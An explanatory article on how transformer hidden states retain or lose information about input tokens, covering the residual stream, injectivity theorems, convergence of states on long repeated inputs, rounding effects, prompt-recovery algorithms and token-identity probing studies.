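# How token information is kept and lost in transformer hidden states before the output head

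## How a transformer carries tokens to its output head

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Inside the model, each input token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A series of layers changes this vector, and a last component, the output head, turns the final version into the probabilities.

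Researchers want to know what information about the original text these vectors retain at each layer. The vectors of different tokens often become more similar in later layers. This could hurt the model's predictions if the information that distinguishes the tokens is lost, but if the differences have only become small, the model may still be able to use them. Which of these happens depends on what each part of the model can do to a vector.

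### The layer update

The model starts by looking up each token in the embedding matrix E, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for the token at position i is its embedding, and it is the first vector at that position, hᵢ⁽⁰⁾. Every layer then makes two additions to it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) write out the update for a modern transformer in an appendix to *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. In slightly simplified notation, layer l computes

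uᵢ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Attention(Norm(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾))ᵢ

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = uᵢ + FeedForward(Norm(uᵢ))

where Norm is a rescaling step. The old vector passes through untouched, and the layer only adds to it. After any layer, then, the vector equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this running sum. They describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. In their terms a layer "reads" when it applies a matrix to the stream and "writes" when it adds its result. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

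Attention runs as several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies every normalised state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key of every position up to and including i. A softmax converts these products into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i, in effect copying information from some positions to another.

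The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that runs at each position separately and can combine features already in that position's state. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention heads read from all positions up to the current one, while feed-forward layers read only from the current one. Any trace of an earlier token in a later position's state therefore arrived through attention.

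### One prompt from start to finish

In the example prompt "Mira Voss thanked Mira", we assume each word is one token. The name is invented, so a model has no memorised link from "Mira" to "Voss" and has to get the continuation from the prompt.

The tokeniser turns the words into indices, say 17, 52, 8 and 17. Both occurrences of "Mira" have the same index and therefore the same row of E. Some models add a position vector to each embedding to distinguish the two. Others, including those of Monea and colleagues, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

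Two layers are enough to find "Voss", through a mechanism that interpretability researchers call an induction head. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it:

1. A head in layer 1 attends to the preceding position and writes a copy of that token into the current state. The state at "Voss" now also holds "Mira", and the state at the final "Mira" also holds "thanked".
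2. A head in layer 2, working at the final "Mira", compares its own token with the copies that layer 1 wrote. It finds a match at "Voss" and copies the contents of that state to the last position.
3. The output head reads what the layer 2 head wrote, and "Voss" gets the highest score.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, work out what a state contains after two such heads have acted. With the words of the prompt in place of their letters, the last state is

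h₄⁽²⁾ = e(Mira) + p(4) + V₁[e(thanked) + p(3)] + V₂[e(Voss) + p(2)] + V₂V₁[e(Mira) + p(1)]

Here e is a token embedding, p is a position embedding, and V₁ and V₂ are the matrices through which the two heads write. One vector holds eight embeddings, four of tokens and four of positions, which in this case represent the entire prompt in order. The embeddings stay separate because V₁ and V₂ rotate each contribution into its own subspace, at right angles to all the others. A third head, or the output head, can pick out any of the eight by reading along the right directions.

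Musat and colleagues also trained a small model of this kind, with two layers of one head each and no feed-forward parts, on sequences of four token pairs followed by a query. The model completed 77% of the pairs correctly on tokens it could not have memorised. When they deleted all its learned weights except the components for the three steps above, accuracy was still 75%. When they kept only two of the three components, accuracy fell to 5% or less.

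The clean separation is partly built into the setup. The proofs assume embeddings at right angles to each other, the trained model had fixed writing matrices, and Musat and colleagues chose its width of 128 to give each of four blocks exactly 32 coordinates. Their scheme needs one block for every route through the heads, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need 13¹² blocks, or about 23 trillion. The model of that shape in Monea and colleagues' experiments has only 768 coordinates, so a real model has to leave most routes unused or let their contents overlap.

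Elhage and colleagues note that halfway up a 50-layer model, the feed-forward neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. They suggest that the layers communicate "in superposition", packing more features into the stream than it has dimensions, which causes some interference.

### From the last state to a probability

After the top layer, L, the output head normalises the state and takes its dot product with one row of a matrix for each vocabulary entry. In the model of Monea and colleagues this matrix is E again, so the score of token v is

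s(v) = E(v) · Norm(hᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾)

and a softmax over the scores gives the probability

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

Training minimizes the average of −ln p over positions, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, the loss at that position is 2.3 nats.

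Many models reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix, and others learn a separate one. Dar, Geva and colleagues note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) that the GPT family has a linear head, whereas models such as BERT put a non-linear layer before the output matrix. With a linear head, a difference between two hidden states affects the prediction only if it changes some of their dot products with the token vectors in the output matrix.

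The output head can make only limited use of whatever the last state preserves of the token it started from. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the head. Such a model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every deeper transformer has the same direct path, which still contributes only this kind of statistic. The rest of the prediction has to come from what the layers add.

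### Erasing and rescaling

Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes into a subspace persists, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "unless another layer actively deletes it". A later layer can delete it by adding its negative. For example, if an earlier head wrote V₁e(thanked) into the state, a later layer that writes −V₁e(thanked) removes it from the sum.

They saw hints that trained models delete information. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and write back something close to the negative of what they read. This evidence is only suggestive because they inferred it from the weights, and they add that such components may delete information only in certain cases. Even a complete deletion affects only the position where it happens. If a layer deleted the word "thanked" from the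 last position, the word would be missing there above that layer but would still be in the state at its own position.

A layer computes its output from the states below it and from fixed weights. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes from this that the full set of states after a layer cannot contain information about the next token that was missing from the full set before it. The layer can, however, rearrange that information so that the head can use it more effectively. A single position can also gain a great deal of information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

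Normalisation affects how large a surviving piece is in the input to each layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. The update above normalises only the copy that each layer reads and leaves the stream unchanged. Suppose an early layer writes a piece of length 1 into a state of length 10. The piece then makes up a tenth of the next layer's input. If later layers bring the state to length 50 and leave the piece alone, it makes up a fiftieth of their input. A later layer can compensate with larger weights, so the piece is fainter but not lost.

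Two hidden states that point in the same direction but differ in length become practically identical after normalisation, so the output head cannot use a difference in length alone.

### Why the top state is different

The attention part of layer l computes its keys and values from h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. The top layer computes them from h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, and there is no layer above it to compute them from h⁽ᴸ⁾. Later positions can therefore use every state below the top, but only the output head uses the top state.

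Information also cannot move down the stack. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that a layer can use only representations from lower layers, even when the model has already computed higher ones for earlier tokens. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of the word "bank": if the model resolves it to "river bank" only deep in the stack, shallower layers at the following tokens cannot use that result.

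Information from the top layer returns to the bottom layer only through the chosen token. In the example, the model outputs "Voss", which enters at position 5 as a fresh embedding. Any other information in the top state at position 4, such as how close the runner-up was, is not passed back. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) puts the capacity of this channel at the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. By comparison, a state of 768 coordinates at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits of memory, although much of that may carry nothing useful.

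Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) note in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that hidden states below the top layer contribute to the prediction at their own position and also prepare information for later positions. Monea and colleagues argue that these two roles compete. The top state is used only for the prediction at its own position. If it no longer shows which tokens came before, later positions are unaffected, and the prediction at its own position suffers only if the output head needed the missing information.

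### Present, readable, used, diverse

The claim that a hidden state has "lost" a token can mean four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Information is present in a hidden state if some function, however complicated, can recover it. It is readable under the stricter condition that a simple decoder, such as a linear map, can recover it. Suppose two coordinates of a state are each either +1 or −1. The state determines whether their signs agree, but no linear map can separate the cases where they agree from those where they differ.

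Information is used if changing it changes what the model outputs. In the idealised "Mira" example, a linear map can read "thanked" from the last state without error, but replacing "thanked" with "phoned" would leave the prediction at "Voss". Trained models can also hold information that is readable but unused. Monea and colleagues built a transformer with two vectors per token, one to store context and one to predict, in which no component reads the top version of the storage vector. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained such a model and tested it with probes, which are small classifiers used to recover a property from a state. The previous token remained easy to read from the storage vector up to and including the top layer, but removing the top storage layer did not raise the loss.

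Diversity is the number of directions over which a set of states spreads. It is the property most easily confused with the other three. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction, so they are nearly identical by that measure, but a linear map that keeps only the second coordinate separates them. Random vectors spread over every available direction but hold no information about the text.

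## Whether hidden states lose the input at all

Two theorems about transformers seem to contradict each other. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer almost certainly gives every prompt a different last-token state, so the state determines the whole prompt. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last-token states of some different prompts come arbitrarily close to each other.

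The theorems are compatible. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, however close the outputs are. In practice the size of the gap matters, because computers round numbers and a small enough gap disappears.

### The proof of injectivity

With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many possible prompts. Let θ stand for all the weights of the model and r(s; θ) for the last-token state after the top layer on prompt s. Two prompts s and s′ collide if r(s; θ) = r(s′; θ). Nikolaou and colleagues show in four steps that collisions almost never happen:

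1. The state is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the usual smooth activation functions are analytic, and so is normalisation with a small constant under the square root. Any finite combination of such functions is analytic too, and a transformer is one.
2. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² is therefore analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
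3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the pair. If the prompts differ at the last position, switch off the layers so that the last state is just the embedding plus the position vector. If they differ only earlier, make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy that token into the last state.
4. Random initial weights from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, land in a set of measure zero with probability zero. Training does not change this. A gradient step θ − η∇L(θ) can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but outside another set of measure zero it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps.

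There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets still has measure zero. The training result covers gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of batches.

The theorem doesn't prevent two prompts from having nearly identical states. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and one prompt gives the state 1 + θ while another gives 3 − θ. The states are equal only at θ = 1, and a random draw has no chance of hitting that value exactly. But if θ is 1.0001, the states differ by only 0.0002.

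*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last-token state at every layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the output probabilities, which would then uniquely determine the prompt in exact arithmetic.

### What the proof assumes

A model can be built by hand to have collisions, where different inputs produce the same hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of two vocabulary entries with identical embeddings. Swapping one for the other does not change the output of any later layer. In theory, random initialisation makes such collisions impossible.

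The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes weights and states are real numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss points out that the theorem does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in training. On a computer, weights can take only finitely many values, and any finite set of points has measure zero, so the argument in step 4 does not strictly apply to any actual model.

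For long prompts, strict injectivity is impossible on a computer. A state with 768 coordinates of 16 bits each can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are more prompts of 750 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so measurement is needed to determine whether any two texts that people would actually write share a state.

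### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text corpus and Python code. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion per layer, and counted a pair as a collision if the distance was below 10⁻⁶. They found none in any model. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
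| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

These values are rough. Elsewhere the same paper gives 1.274 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about twice the figure above.

They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3-1B, again without a collision. In GPT-2, the smallest distance between states rose with prompt length at first, then levelled off.

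The distances in the table grow with depth, but so does the length of the states. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average state length, the ratio stayed roughly constant across layers, so the growth does not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better. He tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on up to 100,000 texts and found no identical states in full precision.

He then rounded the stored states more coarsely. Rounding keeps all the states distinct if it moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two. He still found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but that is a different test, because coarse weights change the function the model computes and leave the states at higher precision.

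Von Strauss also reports that longer prompts have a smaller distance per differing token. This is weaker evidence of compression than it sounds, because he sampled pairs of unrelated texts, which differ at almost every position. The number of differing tokens therefore grows with length, and the ratio falls even if the distance stays the same.

Ordinary rounding errors can be as large as some of these gaps. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the states of TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit number formats. Averaged over 50 maths problems, the same prompt's states in the two formats were 0.002 apart after the first layer and 0.93 apart after the last, which is more than the smallest last-layer distance in the table for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that telling the closest prompts apart may require using the same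 number format as the original computation.

All of these tests used natural text or slight extensions of it, and none included the long runs of repeated tokens for which Barbero and colleagues predict information loss.

### Recovering the prompt from its states

Injectivity guarantees that the prompt can in principle be worked out from the last state, but it does not provide a practical method. Nikolaou and colleagues offer an algorithm, SIPIT, for an easier problem in which the attacker has the states at every position of one layer, for example from a leaked cache. It works from left to right:

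1. Start with an empty prompt.
2. At position t, pick a candidate token, append it to the tokens recovered so far and run the model.
3. Compare the resulting state at position t with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position.
4. Otherwise try another candidate, using the gradient of the mismatch to choose a promising one.

For a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a prompt of T tokens, confirming one token at a time takes at most T × |V| trials. The algorithm could not do this with only the last state, and a blind search would range over |V|ᵀ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

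SIPIT recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

These results show little about how much of the early prompt survives in the last state. SIPIT already has the earlier tokens when it reaches position t, so the state there only has to distinguish the possible tokens at that position.

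Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower search on the same kind of data. For each position, their method adjusts a continuous vector by gradient descent until the model produces nearly the observed state. Only then does it look up the nearest token embeddings, test them in order and commit to one. On ten-token web prompts in GPT-2 Small, success depended heavily on the search budget:

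| Setting | Gradient steps per token | Candidates tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | up to 600 | up to 100 | 35% |
| Baseline | up to 1,000 | up to 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | up to 2,000 | up to 10,000 | 97.5% |

The fast setting recovered only 10% of Wikipedia prompts. SIPIT reached 100% on 100 of the web prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster than the two more thorough settings. The states contained enough information for another method to succeed, so the failures came from the search. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, and the correct token was usually near the top of the candidate list. The method could also detect its mistakes, because a wrong token left a mismatch orders of magnitude larger than a correct one did.

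*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) comes closer to testing the last state alone. Bell took the last-token state from a middle layer of Mistral-7B, added noise and asked an attacker to pick the right prompt from 500 candidates. With three ordinary kinds of noise, the attacker was still right 93–95% of the time when the next-token distribution had shifted by about 7 nats, enough to ruin the predictions. Picking one natural text out of 500 is much easier than reconstructing it, but the experiment shows that a single state can still identify the prompt after noise has ruined the next-token prediction.

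### Prompts whose states converge

Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more, for example n ones and n + 1 ones. They prove that if the influence of position fades to zero with distance, the difference between the two last-token states goes to zero as n grows.

Softmax attention can make the last hidden states of two long sequences nearly equal when the sequences differ by one extra token and end in the same token. Attention takes a weighted average, and if a head's scores stay within fixed bounds, each token's weight is at most a constant divided by the sequence length n. An extra token therefore changes the average less as n grows. Because the residual stream at the last position also starts from the same embedding in both sequences, the two states are nearly equal after the first layer. The inputs to the second layer are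 then nearly equal, and the same holds for each later layer. If the last tokens differed, the residual stream could keep the states apart.

The theorem applies to a fixed model as the prompt length grows without limit, while the injectivity theorem covers prompts up to a fixed length. The gap can therefore be positive at any given length, as Nikolaou and colleagues prove, and still shrink towards zero as the length increases.

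Barbero and colleagues compared last-layer states in Gemma 7B using prompts that asked the model to count a series of ones. Once n reached about 50, the states for n and n + 1 ones differed by about the smallest amount the number format could represent. The states converged more slowly when the sequence consisted of random digits. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

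*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that sparse attention can avoid the convergence. Unlike softmax, sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. If the number of tokens with positive weight stays small, extra tokens with zero weight do not dilute the average.

### A rounding example

Suppose a head attends equally to n ones and one zero, and stores the average of their values in one coordinate. The average is n/(n + 1). Going from n to n + 1 ones changes it by

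(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

which is never zero, so in exact arithmetic the coordinate always reveals n.

Many models store their states in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart. When n ones are averaged with one zero, the change from one n to the next falls below this spacing at n = 15, where it is 1/272. Consecutive averages can still round to different numbers, but the averages for 18 and 19 ones both round to 243/256. From 511 ones on, the average rounds to exactly 1, the same value as without the zero.

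The input length at which the information is lost depends on how the model stores it. If the coordinate holds the weight on the zero, 1/(n + 1), instead of the average, n/(n + 1), its values are closer to zero, where bfloat16 numbers are more closely spaced. All values up to n = 125 then stay distinct, and the zero is not lost at n = 511. Before rounding, the two coordinates carry the same information, and they differ only in that n/(n + 1) includes a large part, close to 1, that barely changes between prompts.

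Equal attention is also the worst case for finding the zero. If a head scores the zero 10 points higher than each of the ones, the zero gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the attention weight of a single one. Among 1,000 ones, the zero then gets 96% of the attention. A model trained to attend to the right token can therefore process much longer inputs before the problem appears.

### Over-squashing

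Barbero and colleagues also ask how strongly the final output depends on each input token. They borrow the term "over-squashing" from research on graph neural networks, where it describes information from many nodes having to pass through a narrow connection. They use the derivative of the normalised last state with respect to the embedding at position i to measure how much a small change in that embedding can change the output.

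The derivative is at most a constant times a sum over all paths from position i to the last position. A path moves up one layer at a time and either stays at its position or moves to a later one. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, where the residual connection adds 1 to the weight at each step that stays in place.

Earlier tokens have more paths to the last position than later ones. In a three-layer model with five tokens, the first token has 15 paths, the fourth has 3 and the fifth has 1. Barbero and colleagues use this to explain why models retrieve information from the start of a long prompt more easily than from the middle. They attribute the advantage of the most recent tokens to training, during which models learn to attend more to them.

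The result is an upper limit, so it can show that a token has little influence but not that it has much. A token with many paths can still have no effect if the attention weights on them are tiny. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input, although changing an embedding normally changes them too. A derivative describes very small changes, whereas replacing one word with another moves the embedding a long way. Low sensitivity by this measure is compatible with injectivity, because it means that the output moves little, and injectivity only requires that it move at all.

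### Counting and copying since 2024

To illustrate their theory, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 simple tasks. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when asked for the first digit of a zero followed by ones. It also got the last digit right more often when they added a hint to check carefully, or replaced the ones with alternating ones and zeros. In counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and the model often answered 100, which suggests that it was guessing a common number.

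*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models newer than Gemini 1.5 copy random strings almost perfectly but still sometimes fail badly on long runs of the same letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. A model can use induction heads to find its place in random text, but every place in a run of identical letters looks the same, so the model has to keep track of how many it has copied to stop at the right point.

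Guo and colleagues also prove a stronger version of the collapse result for computers that round. If a machine repeatedly adds the same number to a running total and rounds each time, the total eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, repeatedly adding 1 gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Their result covers models that either don't represent position or represent it only through a bias on the attention scores that becomes constant beyond some distance. Once a run of identical tokens is long enough, further repetitions leave these models' output scores exactly unchanged, however wide the model is.

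This theorem does not directly explain the failures of frontier models. It does not cover the rotary position scheme that many models use, and it assumes rounding after every addition, while actual software often keeps such sums at higher precision. With 16-bit numbers, the guaranteed threshold is at least 65,536 repetitions per layer, far more than 300.

Their experiments show that the problem depends on how a model represents position. They trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, models with five standard position schemes, including rotary, correctly copied on average fewer than 26% of strings made of one repeated letter. A smaller two-layer model copied all of them using a head that rotates the values it copies by an angle that depends on distance. When this head attends to a marker at the start of the string, its output therefore also encodes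 how far away the marker is. When they rotated the queries and keys instead, the model copied every letter correctly but never stopped at the right place.

A model can give a wrong count while its hidden state still holds the right number. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count repeated words in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when "apple" appeared ten times, yet a linear probe could read the number of words from its last-token state almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding. A feed-forward block near the top of the model pushed the answer to 8. Removing that block's output did not produce the right answer, so the block is probably only part of the cause.

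The probe may have detected prompt length, since all prompts followed the same template and only the number of words varied. Length would still be enough to tell the lists apart. But the lists had only 3 to 15 words, so the experiment does not test the long sequences for which Barbero and colleagues predict that states merge.

Copying can also fail without repetition. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters copied lists of up to 256 numbers without error, but correctly copied only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers and none with more than 512. A single error in a list counts as a failure, so these results cannot show whether a particular hidden state had lost information.

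### Usable information

The standard measure of information cannot capture the difference between a wide gap and a tiny one. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If f is injective, anyone who knows f(X) can in principle work out X, so for any target Y

I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

At every layer where the map from prompt to last-token state is injective, the state has, in exact arithmetic, as much mutual information with any property of the prompt as the prompt itself has. This holds whether the states of two different prompts are 10 apart or 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Any reported fall in mutual information between two such layers must therefore come from rounding, added noise or the estimation method.

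Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the decoder into account. Choose a family 𝒱 of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f takes a state x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family achieves:

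H𝒱(Y | X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −ln f[X](Y)

The usable information is the improvement over the best decoder in the family that does not see the state:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | ∅) − H𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible decoder, this equals mutual information. For a smaller family it can be much lower, and unlike mutual information it can increase when a layer processes the state. In the earlier example, two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the decoder has to predict whether their signs agree. A linear decoder gets 0 nats of usable information from them. If a layer multiplies them and writes the product into a third coordinate, a linear decoder gets ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, although the state contains no new information.

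The measure can also depend on how close two states are. Suppose a coordinate is +0.0005 when a list has an odd number of items and −0.0005 when it has an even number, and both cases are equally common. A logistic classifier, which turns a weighted coordinate into a probability, can extract nearly all of the 0.69 nats of information about odd versus even if its weight is unlimited. If its weight cannot exceed 1, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.500125 and extracts 0.00025 nats.

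A probe's weights can usually grow during training until the probe can detect a distinction this small, but the output head of a finished model has fixed weights, so the distinction will barely affect the prediction unless an earlier layer amplifies it.

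## How readable input tokens are at each layer

A simple decoder may fail to recover the input token from a hidden state that in principle identifies it. Researchers measure how much such a decoder can recover by training a separate probe on each layer's hidden states to predict the input token at that position. Accuracy usually starts high and falls with depth. How it falls depends on the model's training objective, the token's position within a word, and the type of probe.

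### Building a token-identity probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and store the hidden state h at every position of one layer, together with the input token there.
2. Choose a map that gives every vocabulary entry v a score s(v), and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Adjust the map to minimise the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The model's own weights stay fixed.
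4. Test the map on new text. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions where the correct token gets the highest score.

A probe's loss on new text estimates how much uncertainty about the input token remains for decoders of the chosen kind, so the probe measures usable information rather than mutual information.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes that learn one vector w(v) for every vocabulary entry v and use the score s(v) = w(v) · h. For Llama-2-7b, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, each probe has about 131 million weights. They trained each probe on 428,000 tokens of text, an average of about 13 per vocabulary entry for Llama-2-7b and 3 for Llama-3-8b. Since some tokens are far more common than others, many entries must have appeared rarely or never, and this kind of probe cannot learn a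 token it has not seen.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, map the state back towards the embedding matrix E instead:

s(v) = α · cos(Ah + b, E(v))

The probe learns the matrix A, the vector b and the scale α, and leaves the model's E unchanged. At a width of 4,096, A has about 17 million weights. The probe can identify a token that was missing from its training text only if the same map works for all tokens.

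### Controls

A probe with many weights can memorise an answer for each word, even if the states are not organised by the property it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task for this problem, and Li and Subramani (2025) applied it to 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Their probes predict a word's lexeme, so "walk" and "walked" have the same label. For the control, they assign a random label to every word form and train an identical probe on those labels. They define "selectivity" as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

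Li and Subramani's linear probe identified 98.0% of lexemes correctly in the embedding layer of Pythia-6.9B, but its selectivity was −0.002, meaning the control probe did about as well. They conclude that high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects the surface form of words. A probe for token identity is meant to find surface form, so the high accuracy is still informative here. The control probe has to learn random labels for word forms, which it can do only if it can tell the forms apart. Its accuracy is therefore also a rough measure of token identity, and it fell to 63.1% by the model's top layer.

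Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows how much of the readability comes from the architecture alone. Even with random weights, the embedding is still part of the residual stream. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) cite an earlier experiment in which untrained LSTMs preserved word identity better than trained ones. They argue that only training forces a network to forget its input. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern when they probed Pythia-6.9B between training steps 1 and 111,000. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then declined. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to preserve its tokens.

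Another check, shuffling the labels, tests the fitting procedure itself. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses a probe on early layers to predict whether a model will successfully join the pieces of a split word. With shuffled labels, the probe ranked a random success above a random failure 49–52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### How the training objective changes what is kept

Brunner, Liu and colleagues studied BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). BERT is a masked model, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through BERT and, for each layer, trained a linear map from the hidden states back to the input vectors. The map for the last of the 12 layers recovered 93% of the tokens.

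The task was fairly easy because the map only had to pick the right token from the tokens in the same example. With 58 tokens per example on average, random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, compared with 0.003% for BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000. The input vectors also included the position embedding, so the map could have used position to find the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the result, since other research found that BERT discards most position information after layer 3.

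Li and Subramani's probes chose among all the lexemes in their data. For the same size of BERT, the accuracy of their linear probes fell from 85.8% at the embeddings to 50.7% at the top layer. The two studies used different labels and fitting methods, but the gap suggests that the other study's 93% depends heavily on its short list of candidates.

Masked training also encourages a model to represent the input token near the top, because at most positions the correct output is the input token. To test the effect of the training objective, Voita and colleagues trained transformers with the same six-layer architecture, data and initial weights on three tasks: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens and translating. They sorted the states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about its token.

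- In the next-token model, the information about the input token fell steadily with depth.
- In the masked model, it fell at first and then returned in the top two layers.
- In the translation model, it fell much less. The part that writes the translation still needs to know which words the source contained.

A second test gave almost the same curves. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues combined 1,000 occurrences of the word with 9,000 occurrences of its ten most similar words, then counted how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the next-token and translation models, the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the higher layers, while in the masked model they separated again.

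Since injective layers preserve mutual information, the measured drop must come from the clustering, which ignores small differences within a cluster. The experiment still shows that token identity stops being one of the main differences between states.

Voita and colleagues looked at positions where they had replaced the input token with a random one, to see where the masked model's recovery comes from. At these positions, information about the replacement fell with depth and information about the original token rose. The top layers were building the prediction, which normally matches the input. Brunner and colleagues' result for BERT is therefore a poor guide to next-token models, where the output at a position is a different token from the input.

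### Earlier tokens

Earlier tokens reach a state only through attention and are usually harder to read from it than the current token. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues recovered neighbouring tokens much less often than the current token, and success fell with distance and depth. Voita and colleagues found that in deeper layers of their next-token model, the previous token had less influence on which states were close together, while the next token had more.

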